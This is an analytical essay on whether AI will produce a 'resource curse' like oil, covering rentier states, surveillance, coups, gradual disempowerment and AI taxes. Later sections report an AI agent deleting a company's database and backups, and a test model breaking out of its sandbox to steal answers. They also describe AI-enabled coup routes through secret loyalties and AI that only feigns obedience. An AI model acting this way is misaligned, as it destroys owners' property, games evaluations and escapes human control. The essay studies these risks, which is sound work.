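Many oil states were poor and undemocratic when oil money started to arrive, whereas AI is concentrated in countries that were already rich or powerful. According to Carvalho, private investors put $335 billion into AI in the United States and $104 billion in China between 2013 and 2023. The next largest totals were $22 billion in Britain, $13 billion in Israel and $11 billion in Canada. All five countries except China are democracies.

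Norway was in a similar position when it found oil. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who says the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, reliable courts and a press that watched the government closely. They think few other countries can match this. But voters can matter even in countries without Norway's institutions. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that people who might lose out from AI still have considerable political power. The US government could tax the leading AI companies, take them over or ban some kinds of automation, so the companies have reason to offer concessions.

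Rich democracies also already have taxes and a social safety net, as The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* observes. A government that already pays pensions to millions of people can send them a share of AI income much more easily than Equatorial Guinea's government could have built a welfare state in the 1990s.

Some democracies are also weaker than Norway's was. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites ratings from the research project V-Dem, which show that the level of democracy the average person lived under in 2024 had fallen to its 1985 level. Autocracies now outnumber democracies 91 to 88, and nearly 40% of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more autocratic.

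Debt could also make democracies less careful with AI. Norway chose to develop its oil gradually. Carvalho doubts that Western governments will be as patient with AI, because they need growth to keep their promises to voters. In the United States, federal debt is more than 120% of GDP, and the Treasury estimates the government's unfunded obligations over the next 75 years at $79.5 trillion, nearly all for Social Security and Medicare. A government in that position would be reluctant to restrain the companies it was counting on for growth.

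On balance, this difference still weakens the prediction more than any other, at least for the first few years, because the people AI replaces would be able to vote on what happens to the money from AI before those in power got used to ignoring them.

### Can a government hold on to computing power?

An oil company cannot take its oil field to another country. The company has the stronger bargaining position before it invests, because the government wants the wells. But once the company has spent billions on drilling, the government can tax it more heavily. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain". It helps explain how governments gained such a large share of oil profits in the 1970s.

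A finished data center is hard to move too, but its chips become outdated within several years. A government that raises taxes after a data center opens can collect more until the company needs new chips, which it can install in another country. The company can therefore bargain again with each new generation of chips. That makes it harder for most governments to rely on AI income, and easier for companies to get low taxes and weak rules by making countries compete for data centers.

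Computing has already begun to spread. In 2025 President Trump agreed to sell advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Foreign Affairs reports that a site in Abu Dhabi could become the world's largest AI computing cluster. The Gulf's sovereign wealth funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure that year.

Moving the machines to another country doesn't necessarily give that country control over them. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) argues that whoever has legal authority over an AI company also has authority over its models, wherever they run. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on the American company Anthropic, which responded by disabling its two most capable models worldwide. A data center owner in Abu Dhabi could not have prevented that. Control over the chips is harder to enforce, and The Washington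 Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* describes significant loopholes in the Gulf even after new American rules.

No single country controls the whole AI supply, however. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues that a state can capture oil where it comes out of the ground, while computing power depends on separate chokepoints in chips, software, energy and data centers. For example, the United States has authority over leading AI companies, but TSMC makes their most advanced chips in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Each of these countries could disrupt the industry, but none could collect all of its income.

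The mobility of computing therefore matters most for countries that host data centers owned by foreigners. These countries are less likely to become rentier states than oil producers were, but this hardly helps their people, because a government that can't tax AI has less money to share. The United States and China have much more control over their own companies.

### Is AI a case of Dutch disease?

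Dutch disease, in which a boom in one industry damages others, is named after the Netherlands, which discovered natural gas near Groningen in 1959. Foreigners bought guilders to pay for the gas, which strengthened the currency and hurt other Dutch exporters. Households and businesses had plenty of cheap energy, but manufacturing declined and unemployment rose. Britain had similar trouble after it found oil in the North Sea.

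Angeloni sees something similar in the American AI boom, but thinks it works through interest rates. The dollar has fallen over the past two years, so an expensive currency can't be the cause. Technology companies have borrowed so much that they have helped push up long-term interest rates for everyone else. A bakery that would earn 6% a year on the cost of a new oven will buy it if it can borrow at 5%, but not at 7%. Angeloni cites Oxford Economics data showing strong investment in information technology and flat or falling investment in other industries. He also blames the Trump administration's unpredictable policies for much of the rise in borrowing costs.

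Frankel (2026) argues in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?* that rising oil and gas production need not crowd out manufacturing, and cites the experience of the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway. The article is about fossil fuels, but it gives good reason not to assume that an AI boom must ruin other industries. AI can also make those industries more productive, which could outweigh the higher cost of borrowing.

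Dutch disease and the intelligence curse have different implications for workers. In a typical oil boom, oil money increases demand for local services such as construction and restaurants, so wages there rise and manufacturers have to pay more to keep their staff. Labor-replacing AI would push wages down because employers would no longer need people. A government could cure Dutch disease, with low interest rates and thriving factories, and still have no financial reason to educate anyone if machines ran the factories. Dutch disease could do damage much sooner, though, because it requires only a large investment boom, not AI that can replace everybody.

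### Which way does each difference point?

The table shows how each difference affects Drago and Laine's prediction that states and firms would stop investing in people.

| How AI differs from oil | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| AI can do people's jobs as well as bring in revenue | Strengthens it |
| Private companies own most of the AI | Weakens it for states, but gives a few firms more power |
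| Competition could shrink the rents | Makes rentier states less likely, but pushes wages lower |
| AI does not run out | Strengthens it slightly |
| AI might replace soldiers and officials | Strengthens it most, especially in autocracies |
| The world has no foreign customers | Weakens it during the transition, but perhaps not afterward |
| AI is arriving first in rich countries, several of them old democracies | Weakens it most, at least in the early years |
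| Companies can move computing power abroad | Makes rentier states less likely, but leaves many governments with less to spend on people |

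## Does the analogy predict rule by a few people or the loss of human control?

Every oil state has depended on human soldiers, police and officials, so oil states are limited evidence for premise 3, the claim that AI weakens people's power to threaten their rulers. Iran's last shah had a huge oil income and one of the best-equipped armies in the Middle East. He didn't need taxes from his oil workers or soldiers, but he needed the workers to pump oil and the soldiers to obey orders. In the autumn of 1978 oil workers went on strike, and output fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million. Soldiers deserted in growing numbers. On 11 February 1979, after the shah had fled, the generals declared the army neutral, and his last government collapsed the same day.

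Bahrain's rulers have reduced that risk by recruiting many of their police abroad, especially in Pakistan, and keeping the country's Shia majority out of the security forces. When mass protests broke out in 2011, those forces stayed loyal and the monarchy survived. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also sent reinforcements, so recruitment alone doesn't explain the monarchy's survival.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which human security forces restrain a government. Soldiers may overthrow a government that badly harms the communities they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. They can also refuse particular orders, alone or as a unit. Robots don't come from a community, and whether they refuse an order depends on their design. If robots replaced most soldiers, both restraints would weaken even if the public was just as angry. The threat of revolt that Eibl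 and Hertog credit for Oman's clinics would weaken too.

### Could a dictator do without henchmen?

Dictators also have to worry about the people who work for them. A brilliant general can win wars but is also well placed to seize power, so dictators often promote loyal but mediocre people, and the state works badly as a result. In *The AI Autocrat*, Gunitsky and Schneier (2026) argue that AI offers two ways out of this trade-off between loyalty and competence.

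A ruler can use AI to watch subordinates more closely or to replace them. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. An AI news anchor won't protest on air, whereas in March 2022 an editor at Russia's Channel One ran onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. Two years later Margarita Simonyan, who runs the state network RT, told an interviewer that some of its anchors did not exist and that AI produced their faces and voices.

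Both methods have limits. Local governments began to drop Zero Trust in 2019, under pressure from the officials it monitored. AI systems also need engineers to maintain and retrain them, and a ruler can't easily judge such technical work. Gunitsky and Schneier compare these engineers to the Praetorian Guard, which protected Rome's emperors and sometimes replaced them. An engineer could help a rebel general just by delaying the right alert by a few hours. The Russian government seems to know how much it needs IT specialists. After many left the country in 2022, it gave those who stayed deferments from conscription and cheaper mortgages.

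Labor-replacing AI could remove this limit, because it would also be able to maintain and retrain AI. The ruler would then depend on the AI systems instead of the engineers, and would find the systems' work even harder to check.

*Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) raises the more immediate difficulty that surveillance can identify a protester, but the arrest still depends on a police officer, who can shirk, defect or disobey. This describes policing today well, but it counts against Drago and Laine's forecast only if robots remain unable to do the officer's job.

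AI might also change which people a ruler relies on. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, suggests that AI wealth could create new elites who owe their success to the leader, and whom the leader could rely on instead of established party officials and officers. In China, one of Xi Jinping's closest allies heads the commission that oversees science and technology. The state has promoted AI firms that follow Xi's priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire offers this as a suspicion and thinks it is too early to know how far it goes.

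In research on dictatorships that opened up their economies, Kaire argues that leaders often repress outsiders to reassure powerful insiders whose support they need. By that logic, a leader whose insiders had grown weaker would have one less reason to repress outsiders, but would be no more answerable to the public.

### Does AI surveillance already prevent unrest?

China provides the best evidence on whether AI is weakening the power motive. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched news reports of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with contracts in which police and other security agencies bought facial-recognition AI. They compared each prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, with itself over time.

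Purchases rose in the quarter after unrest. Roughly 18 more incidents (one standard deviation) led to about 0.7 more contracts (0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter.

Something else, such as a local economic boom, might cause both unrest and spending on AI. To address this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the part of unrest they could predict from local weather on days when unrest was also happening elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. But this method depends on splitting the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24, which is probably the safer figure to use.

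Purchases show only that officials believe the technology works. To test whether it does, Beraja and colleagues looked at times when the weather favored unrest. Such weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already built up more police AI, while AI bought by other public bodies made no such difference. Agencies that bought more AI also hired fewer police afterward and shifted toward skilled desk jobs, so AI has begun to replace some police recruits while creating work for new kinds of staff.

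The AI companies also gained. Two years after a company won its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Its chance of starting to export tripled. Governments that fear unrest can therefore pay for the development of better surveillance, which other governments can then buy.

*AI-tocracy* tests whether surveillance reduces local unrest, which is a much smaller matter than surviving a revolution. It does not conclude that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. The intelligence curse also predicts that governments with less to fear will spend less on schools and clinics, and a fall in protests doesn't show that.

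Surveillance systems also make mistakes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that rulers have to choose between punishing innocent people and missing real threats. Suppose a city of 10 million people contains 1,000 organizers who could start a revolt. A system that identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will list 900 organizers and about 100,000 innocent people. Arresting everyone on the list could start the revolt that the arrests were supposed to prevent. If the police demand stronger evidence, the system might wrongly flag only 5,000 people but miss half the organizers. According to the article, this trade-off is why China has repeatedly tightened control and then abruptly loosened it. Better AI could reduce both kinds of error, so the dilemma may become less severe.

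Activists can use AI too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein, 2026) argues that it helps them organize and makes corruption harder to hide. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports that surveillance has made it significantly harder for Chinese dissidents to organize anonymously, but it does not treat AI as decisive.

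Premise 3 therefore seems right about the direction of change in a capable autocracy, but nobody has shown that AI has made revolt hopeless anywhere. The Chinese evidence is also a poor guide to democracies, where people mainly threaten their rulers by voting.

### Rulers who bought their soldiers

Some medieval rulers fought without relying on their own subjects. From the ninth century, many Muslim rulers bought boys from outside the Islamic world, often Turks from the Central Asian steppe, and trained them as slave soldiers called mamluks. Kings in western Europe got their soldiers mostly from landowning nobles, who could ask for something in return.

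In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013), Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney compared how long rulers reigned in Western Europe and the Muslim world. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century, but Europe's then became longer. Blaydes and Chaney argue that European kings who needed nobles' soldiers had to accept limits on their power, which gave the nobles less reason to overthrow them. Muslim rulers with slave armies had less need to bargain, so local notables never gained the same leverage.

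This supports the idea that a ruler who no longer needs people's military service will concede less to them, but not that such a ruler becomes impossible to remove. The Abbasid caliph al-Mu'tasim built up a large corps of Turkish slave soldiers in the 830s. In 861 Turkish guards murdered his son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil. Over the next nine years, Turkish troops deposed or killed at least three of the four caliphs who followed. In Egypt, slave soldiers known as mamluks killed their sultan in 1250 and then ruled the country themselves until 1517.

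The comparison has weaknesses as a test of the AI argument. The people who lost leverage were notables, and most peasants in both regions had little leverage to lose. Europe also differed in other ways that could explain its longer reigns. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell, for example, found that European monarchs were harder to depose where the crown passed to the eldest son. And mamluks had ambitions and grievances, which an AI soldier might not have. Still, the history suggests that a ruler who stops depending on his subjects comes to depend on their replacements, and that those replacements may take over.

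### Three ways to lose power

If AI did weaken people's power to threaten their rulers, at least three outcomes could follow:

- Rule by owners. The people who own AI or run the state keep their positions and need everyone else less. They may provide for the population, as Qatar does for its citizens, or neglect it, as Equatorial Guinea has done.
- An AI-enabled coup. One person or a small group uses AI to seize the state.
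- Gradual disempowerment. AI takes over so many roles that people as a whole lose influence, including the owners and officials.

Rule by owners and a coup both concentrate power in human hands. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly distinguishes humans who take over by controlling superintelligent AI from an AI that overpowers humanity. A sudden takeover by AI is a further danger, but it doesn't depend on how governments earn their money.

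Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that a coup today needs many people to cooperate. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is about 12%. If robots cut the number needed to three, the chance rises to 73%. The plotters might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

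Military robots could end up obeying one person. A president who is commander-in-chief can argue that they should follow presidential orders, and in a crisis the government may deploy them before anyone has decided what they should do if an order is illegal. The head of an AI company could also build a secret loyalty into its systems. Once AI did most of the company's research, the head could order it to build the same loyalty into each new generation, until the army was using a compromised system. The last route Forethought describes is that a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a political takeover.

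These scenarios are hypothetical, and those involving the army depend on governments handing much of soldiers' work to machines. They also differ from the intelligence curse in that a coup could happen while most people still had jobs and paid taxes. Labor-replacing AI would matter more after the coup, because the new ruler could ignore strikes and would no longer need even the allies who had helped.

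### How could everyone lose influence?

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control without a coup and without any AI seeking power. In their account, the economy, the state and culture mostly serve people because these systems need people to function. People steer them deliberately by voting or boycotting a company, but also just by working, shopping and talking to one another.

Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of US GDP, so businesses mostly make what people want. If AI did the work, people would have less to spend. Companies would also let AI choose suppliers, investments and staff, because it would make those decisions faster and better than their managers. At first people might grow richer while making fewer decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the extreme case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land,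 energy and raw materials, and people would struggle to afford necessities even as the economy boomed.

The state would need people less as taxpayers and soldiers, and politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant. Elections would continue, but voters and ministers might not understand the choices well enough to change much. Citizens might need an AI to tell them what the law required, much as they sometimes need a lawyer now.

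The argument about culture, which here includes beliefs, values and everyday practices as well as art, is the most speculative of the three. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear too. AI that writes, recommends and reads could keep such ideas going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, the volatile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. AI companies now usually correct this by adjusting their models to keep Sydney from appearing.

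Changes in each area would make the others worse. Companies that profited from AI could lobby for weaker rules and advertise to make AI more acceptable, as tobacco companies once influenced laws and attitudes to smoking. Weaker rules would let them replace more people and earn more. A government that depended on taxes from those companies would have reason to protect them, and could use AI to shape what citizens read and believed. People who came to rely on AI for news, advice and company might be less willing to support limits on it.

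A remedy in one area can also shift the problem to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves an economic problem, but people then rely for their living on a state that no longer depends on them.

### What the oil analogy leaves out

By itself, the analogy supports only a prediction of rule by owners. It explains why rulers who don't depend on taxes might ignore their people, but not why those rulers would lose control themselves. Oil can't make decisions, and every petrostate has had human rulers. In Qatar, for example, the emir and his government decide how to spend the gas money, even though they may not need their citizens' taxes. The analogy predicts an AI-enabled coup only in the weak sense that a very valuable office is worth seizing. Such a coup also requires AI that can replace human accomplices and that obeys the plotters.

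Gradual disempowerment needs three further premises:

1. Owners and officials hand over decisions to AI as well as tasks.
2. Competition punishes those who don't.
3. The AI systems do not reliably serve the people who handed over the decisions.

Governments have started to hand work over to AI. Nathan Sanders and Schneier write that in April 2026 the US government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI, 70% more than in the last year of the Biden administration. The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents take over half of federal government operations within two years. These figures don't show who makes the decisions, because a "use" may be anything from sorting letters to deciding who gets benefits.

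Competition could lead people to hand more decisions to AI. If an online shop's manager approves every price change, and a rival lets an AI change prices every minute, the rival will probably win customers. Armies face the same pressure, because waiting for a human decision could mean losing a battle. But governments can sometimes remove the advantage of speed by slowing everyone down. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for all investors after a sharp fall in prices. Imposing such a pause on rival states is much harder, although competition has usually taken a long time to eliminate states that fell behind.

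The premise about reliability is the hardest to judge. Barath Raghavan and Schneier describe an AI agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April 2026 and deleted a company's database and all its backups. In July an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of an isolated hacking test and into another company's systems to steal the answers. In both cases the AI did something its owners had not intended, but the owners found out and stayed in charge. These incidents show that AI can be unreliable, but not that people are losing control of it.

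People could lose influence even if each AI followed its instructions. If thousands of companies each told their AI to expand the business, and every AI bought as much electricity as it profitably could, households might become unable to afford heating. None of the owners would have asked for this, and none could prevent it alone. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that making individual AI systems obedient isn't enough for this reason.

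### Would human owners stay in charge?

One objection is that the incentives in the oil analogy would work too slowly to matter. Changes in taxes and jobs take years to affect a government's behavior, whereas a coup or a takeover by a hostile AI might take only days. This is a good reason to worry first about who can give orders to military AI. But the slower pressures could make a coup easier, because economic and military competition encourages institutions to use AI to replace people who might have refused to take part. And a country that prevented a coup would still face those pressures.

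Another objection is that obedient AI would keep its owners in charge. This is persuasive for a ruler without serious rivals, who could take time to have each important decision explained and could reject the AI's advice. It is less persuasive for competing owners, as in the electricity example. Obedience also makes a coup easier if the AI obeys the plotters. Forethought argues that AI that only appears obedient could also make a coup possible, and might later seize power from the people it had helped. The mamluks did much the same in Egypt. A coup could therefore be a step toward the loss of human control.

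The idea that owners would stay in charge also depends on people continuing to own the capital, as Trammell and Patel's forecast does. Zvi doubts they would. AI systems will find it difficult to do business if the law doesn't let them own property, but if it does, the systems that invest best will own more and more. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all wealth and earn 15% a year, while people earn 5%, and both reinvest everything they earn. The AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 50 years without taking anything from anyone.

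People might not keep even the smaller share. Zvi notes that powerful groups have often taken the property of wealthy groups that had lost power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who had most of the advantages when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocratic families stayed comfortable for generations, however, so their history looks more like relative than absolute disempowerment.

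Human ownership could still last a long time. A pensioner can own part of a company without understanding its business, because courts and police enforce the claim. Governments could also forbid AI systems from owning property themselves, though this would cause some inconvenience. But if AI replaced the judges and police as well, people's shares would be worth something only as long as those systems followed the law.

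### What would tell the outcomes apart?

A falling labor share is no help, because all three outcomes are compatible with it. Nor is rising inequality between people, at least in the early years. It would be more useful to watch who can still overrule an AI:

| What to watch | Rule by owners | AI-enabled coup | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overruling AI decisions | Owners and officials do it routinely | Only one leader or a small group can do it | Even leaders rarely do it, and lose out when they try |
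| Access to the most capable AI | Owners and state agencies have it | A few people keep it for themselves | Many people may have it, but it gives them little control |
| Security forces | They answer to the existing authorities | They obey one person, openly or secretly | They act with little human review |
| Spending | It follows the wishes of owners and the state | It follows the wishes of the new rulers | A growing part serves purposes no person chose |

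Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much it spends without supervision, and how complex laws become. Legal complexity is a weak measure because laws were becoming longer and harder to understand well before AI could draft them.

How often people overrule AI is also an unreliable measure of their control. A hospital that accepts 99% of an AI's recommendations may have lost control of its decisions, or its AI may be very good. Disagreements are the informative cases, so companies and ministries could record when a responsible person rejected an AI's recommendation, whether the rejection took effect, and what losses followed. If rejections kept taking effect and the losses were bearable, people would still be in charge, whatever had happened to wages.

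Such records would not reveal a secret loyalty, because an AI that had one could behave perfectly until the person it secretly served told it to act. To find the loyalty, independent auditors would need to examine the model and its training data and code, probably with AI tools about as capable as the company's own.

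## Would the remedies used for oil work for AI?

Premise 4 of the argument is that institutions and norms will not hold against the changed incentives. They mostly did hold in two well-documented oil cases, Norway and Alaska. Both were already democracies when they struck oil in the late 1960s, and both created funds to stop politicians from spending the money too fast. These funds are now models for proposals to share the income from AI.

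### How Norway keeps its oil money

Norway claimed the seabed off its coast in 1963, before anyone had found oil there, so companies have always drilled on the state's terms. It taxes their profits at 78%. On a barrel that costs $15 to pump and sells for $70, the state collects about $43 in tax and the company keeps about $12. The state also owns shares in many of the fields and two-thirds of Equinor, the largest producer, so it receives part of the after-tax profits too.

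The Norwegian state's net income from oil goes into a fund that invests only abroad. Buying foreign assets limits the rise in the currency that causes Dutch disease, and it prevents ministers from using the fund to favor domestic companies. The finance ministry sets the strategy and the central bank invests the money. Under a rule from 2001, the government should on average spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. The government estimated that return at 4% a year until 2017 and has used 3% since. The actual return after inflation was 4.3% a year from 1998 to 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*.

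Norway's oil fund held 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.35 trillion, or roughly $420,000 for each Norwegian. Spending 3% of the fund comes to about $12,600 per person a year. The money pays for public services through the ordinary budget and is not paid out to individuals.

The spending rule is only a guideline, so a majority in parliament could drop it. The government spent more than 3% in 2020, during the pandemic. But the rule has survived several changes of government. The Progress Party campaigned for years to spend more of the oil money, yet its leader was finance minister when the government lowered the limit to 3%.

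The economist Holden credits Norway's success to its honest officials, courts and press, but finds it hard to say how far other countries could copy that success, especially those at a very different stage of development. Drago and Laine call the path narrow and shrinking, because freedom around the world had declined for 19 years in a row. Holden's warning applies mostly to poor countries with new oil. It is less discouraging for existing democracies, where Masi and Ricciuti found that oil did little harm.

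Norway's experience has a different weakness as evidence about AI because the Norwegian government still needs its people's work. Norwegians pay income tax and a 25% value-added tax, and taxes on the non-oil economy cover most of the budget. Norway has resisted the temptation to spend its oil windfall, but it has never been tempted to neglect people because their work no longer mattered.

### Alaska's voters and their dividend

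Alaska managed its oil money badly at first. In 1969 a single sale of drilling leases raised $900 million, more than the entire state budget. Within a few years, according to Kaznacheev's *From Oil Wells to Citizens' Wealth* (2026), the state was spending more per person than any other. In 1976 voters amended the constitution to create the Permanent Fund, which receives at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties. Nobody may spend the fund's principal, but since 1982 the state has paid part of its earnings to every resident, including children, as an annual dividend. Kaznacheev cites research that found the dividend keeps 2% to 3% of Alaskans out of poverty and doesn't reduce overall employment.

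For three decades, cutting the dividend seemed politically impossible. In 1999 the state asked voters whether to use some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget, and more than 80% said no. Then the oil price crashed in 2014, and the state, which has no income tax, faced a huge deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's dividend money, and the state supreme court later ruled that he had the power to do so. Since 2018 the legislature has drawn about 5% of the fund's value each year and decided how much of that money to pay out as dividends. In 2025 each resident got about $1,000, the lowest payment ever after adjusting for inflation.

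A 5% draw on an $80 billion fund is $4 billion. Paying $1,000 to each of roughly 740,000 Alaskans costs $740 million, so less than a fifth of the draw now reaches people as cash.

Voters were angry about the cuts. Walker dropped out of his race for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won the election after promising much bigger dividends. But the legislature kept paying less than the old formula required, because a full dividend would have meant deep cuts to services or a new income tax, and many voters disliked those options too. Most of the money went to public services, so the state didn't neglect its people. Still, the dividend cuts took as many dollars per person from a poor family as from a rich one, whereas an income tax would have fallen mainly on people with high incomes.

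Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's oil fund, and politicians have left it alone for fifty years. Only an ordinary law protected the dividend. People who expected to live on a payment from AI would therefore want the constitution to protect it. They would probably also fight harder for it than Alaskans did, because most Alaskans had wages as well.

### A public stake in AI companies

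On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to put a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, including any that reached that size later. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares, and the fund holding them would pay out 5% of its value each year.

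Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the payout could provide more than $1,000 a year for everyone in America. The arithmetic is right, since a 5% payout from a $7 trillion fund is $350 billion, or about $1,020 each. But those payments would leave nothing for health care, education and housing, which the payout is also meant to fund.

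Norway and Alaska spread their money across thousands of companies in many industries. Sanders's fund would hold shares in one industry, so the payment would halve if AI shares lost half their value. Many AI companies also pay little or nothing to shareholders, and in that case the commission would have to sell shares to raise the cash, which would gradually reduce the public control that the bill is meant to create. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years and 18% after twenty.

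The general idea has support in the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed a public fund with stakes in AI, although their proposals fall far short of giving up half the company. Sanders's bill had little chance while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but Sanders will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Those majorities are also too small to override a presidential veto.

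### Taxes on AI use

A token tax would be a much smaller change. In the summer of 2026, three House Democrats introduced a bill that would charge major AI companies 2% of the value of the tokens they process or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%. The money would fund jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care rather than payments to individuals. The bill went to two House committees and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

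At those rates the tax wouldn't raise much. Each $100 billion of AI revenue would bring in $3 billion, or less than $9 per American. It wouldn't save many jobs either, because an AI that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year would cost at most about $300 more.

A tax on revenue would at least reach companies that other taxes miss. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't make a profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. But the tax would fall on revenue rather than rent, and a company losing money would probably try to pass it on to customers.

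Dave Friedman, whose objections Wossnig summarizes, thinks tokens are a bad thing to tax. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without doing less work. The price of a token has also fallen about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge per token could soon exceed the price. The House bill avoids most of these problems by taxing value or revenue.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage tax on AI, which countries would collect where it is used, so that countries that import AI get some of the money. Cloud companies would check the AI companies' token counts. But the proposal exempts AI that businesses buy from other businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. That leaves a large gap, since a firm that replaced all its accountants with AI might pay nothing.

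### How large a basic income could AI pay for?

Universal basic income needs a tax or a fund to pay for it. No country yet pays everyone enough to live on.

Suppose a country produces $90,000 per person a year, which is close to the American figure, and AI rents make up an eighth of that, as in Wossnig's simulation. An extra 30% tax on the rents would fund a yearly payment of

$90,000 × 0.125 × 0.30 = $3,375

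per person, or about $280 a month. At Norway's rate of 78%, the payment would be $8,775. The US poverty line for someone living alone is about $16,000. To reach it, the economy would have to grow to nearly five times its size at the lower tax rate, or nearly twice its size at the higher one.

The government would also have to replace the taxes it had lost on wages. In the earlier example, where the labor share fell from 60% to 10%, revenue fell by 7.5% of national income. Here that would be $6,750 per person, twice what the 30% tax would raise. Wossnig similarly finds that a state that promises a basic income on too thin a tax base can end up with debt that grows out of control. Fast growth would solve the problem. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the 30% tax would fund $33,750 per person. A basic income is therefore least affordable early on, when people may already be losing their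 jobs but the economy hasn't yet grown much.

### Could a government collect the money?

Gas is easier to tax than a rising share price. Norway can meter the gas and look up what it sells for. Much of the gain from AI so far has gone to shareholders, as their shares have risen in value, and the United States normally taxes such gains only when the owner sells. Owners can borrow against their shares instead of selling. If they die holding the shares, their heirs owe no income tax on the gain.

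Collecting the tax in shares avoids this problem. A company with 100 shares can issue another 100 to a public fund, which then owns half of it. The company doesn't need any cash, and nobody has to agree on what it is worth. LPE Project, which supports the idea, cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells and use them to restore the oyster beds of Chesapeake Bay. But taking half a company is a much bigger claim than taking oyster shells, and the owners would certainly argue in court that the government was confiscating their property.

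Companies might also leave. The Center Square quotes critics who expect Sanders's bill to drive AI firms offshore. The bill would still tax a company that moved abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or if mostly the same people owned it, so a company couldn't escape the tax just by changing its address. But a founder could still start the next company in another country to avoid giving up half of it if it succeeded in America.

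A tax on sales is harder to escape, because a company owes it wherever its customers are. In Wossnig's simulation, the taxes that work for a country that imports AI are this one and a tax on license fees leaving the country. Progressive taxes and wealth taxes do more in a country where the companies' owners live, such as the United States.

Governments could also agree not to undercut one another on tax. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, which shows that such deals are possible. But the United States later won an exemption for its multinationals, and most leading AI companies are American.

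### Would a payment leave people with any power?

A person who lives on a government payment depends on the government to keep sending it. In the Gulf, citizens with generous benefits still have little say in government. Wossnig also finds that a basic income funded by income tax leaves wealth almost as unequal as doing nothing. In the model, taxes on wealth reduced the Gini coefficient from about 0.63 to 0.15, where 0 means everyone has the same wealth and a value close to 1 means one person has it all. The numbers depend on the model, but the result makes sense, because people who spend their payment on food and rent don't build wealth.

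Shares with votes would give the public more power than checks do. Under Sanders's bill, the commission could block company decisions that hurt people. But the president would nominate its members, so a president with a loyal Senate could gain great influence over every leading AI company. Forethought's coup scenarios are partly about a leader in that position. As safeguards, the bill would require the president to choose from a list provided by Congress and would limit each party to four of the seven seats. These safeguards would work best in a democracy that was already healthy.

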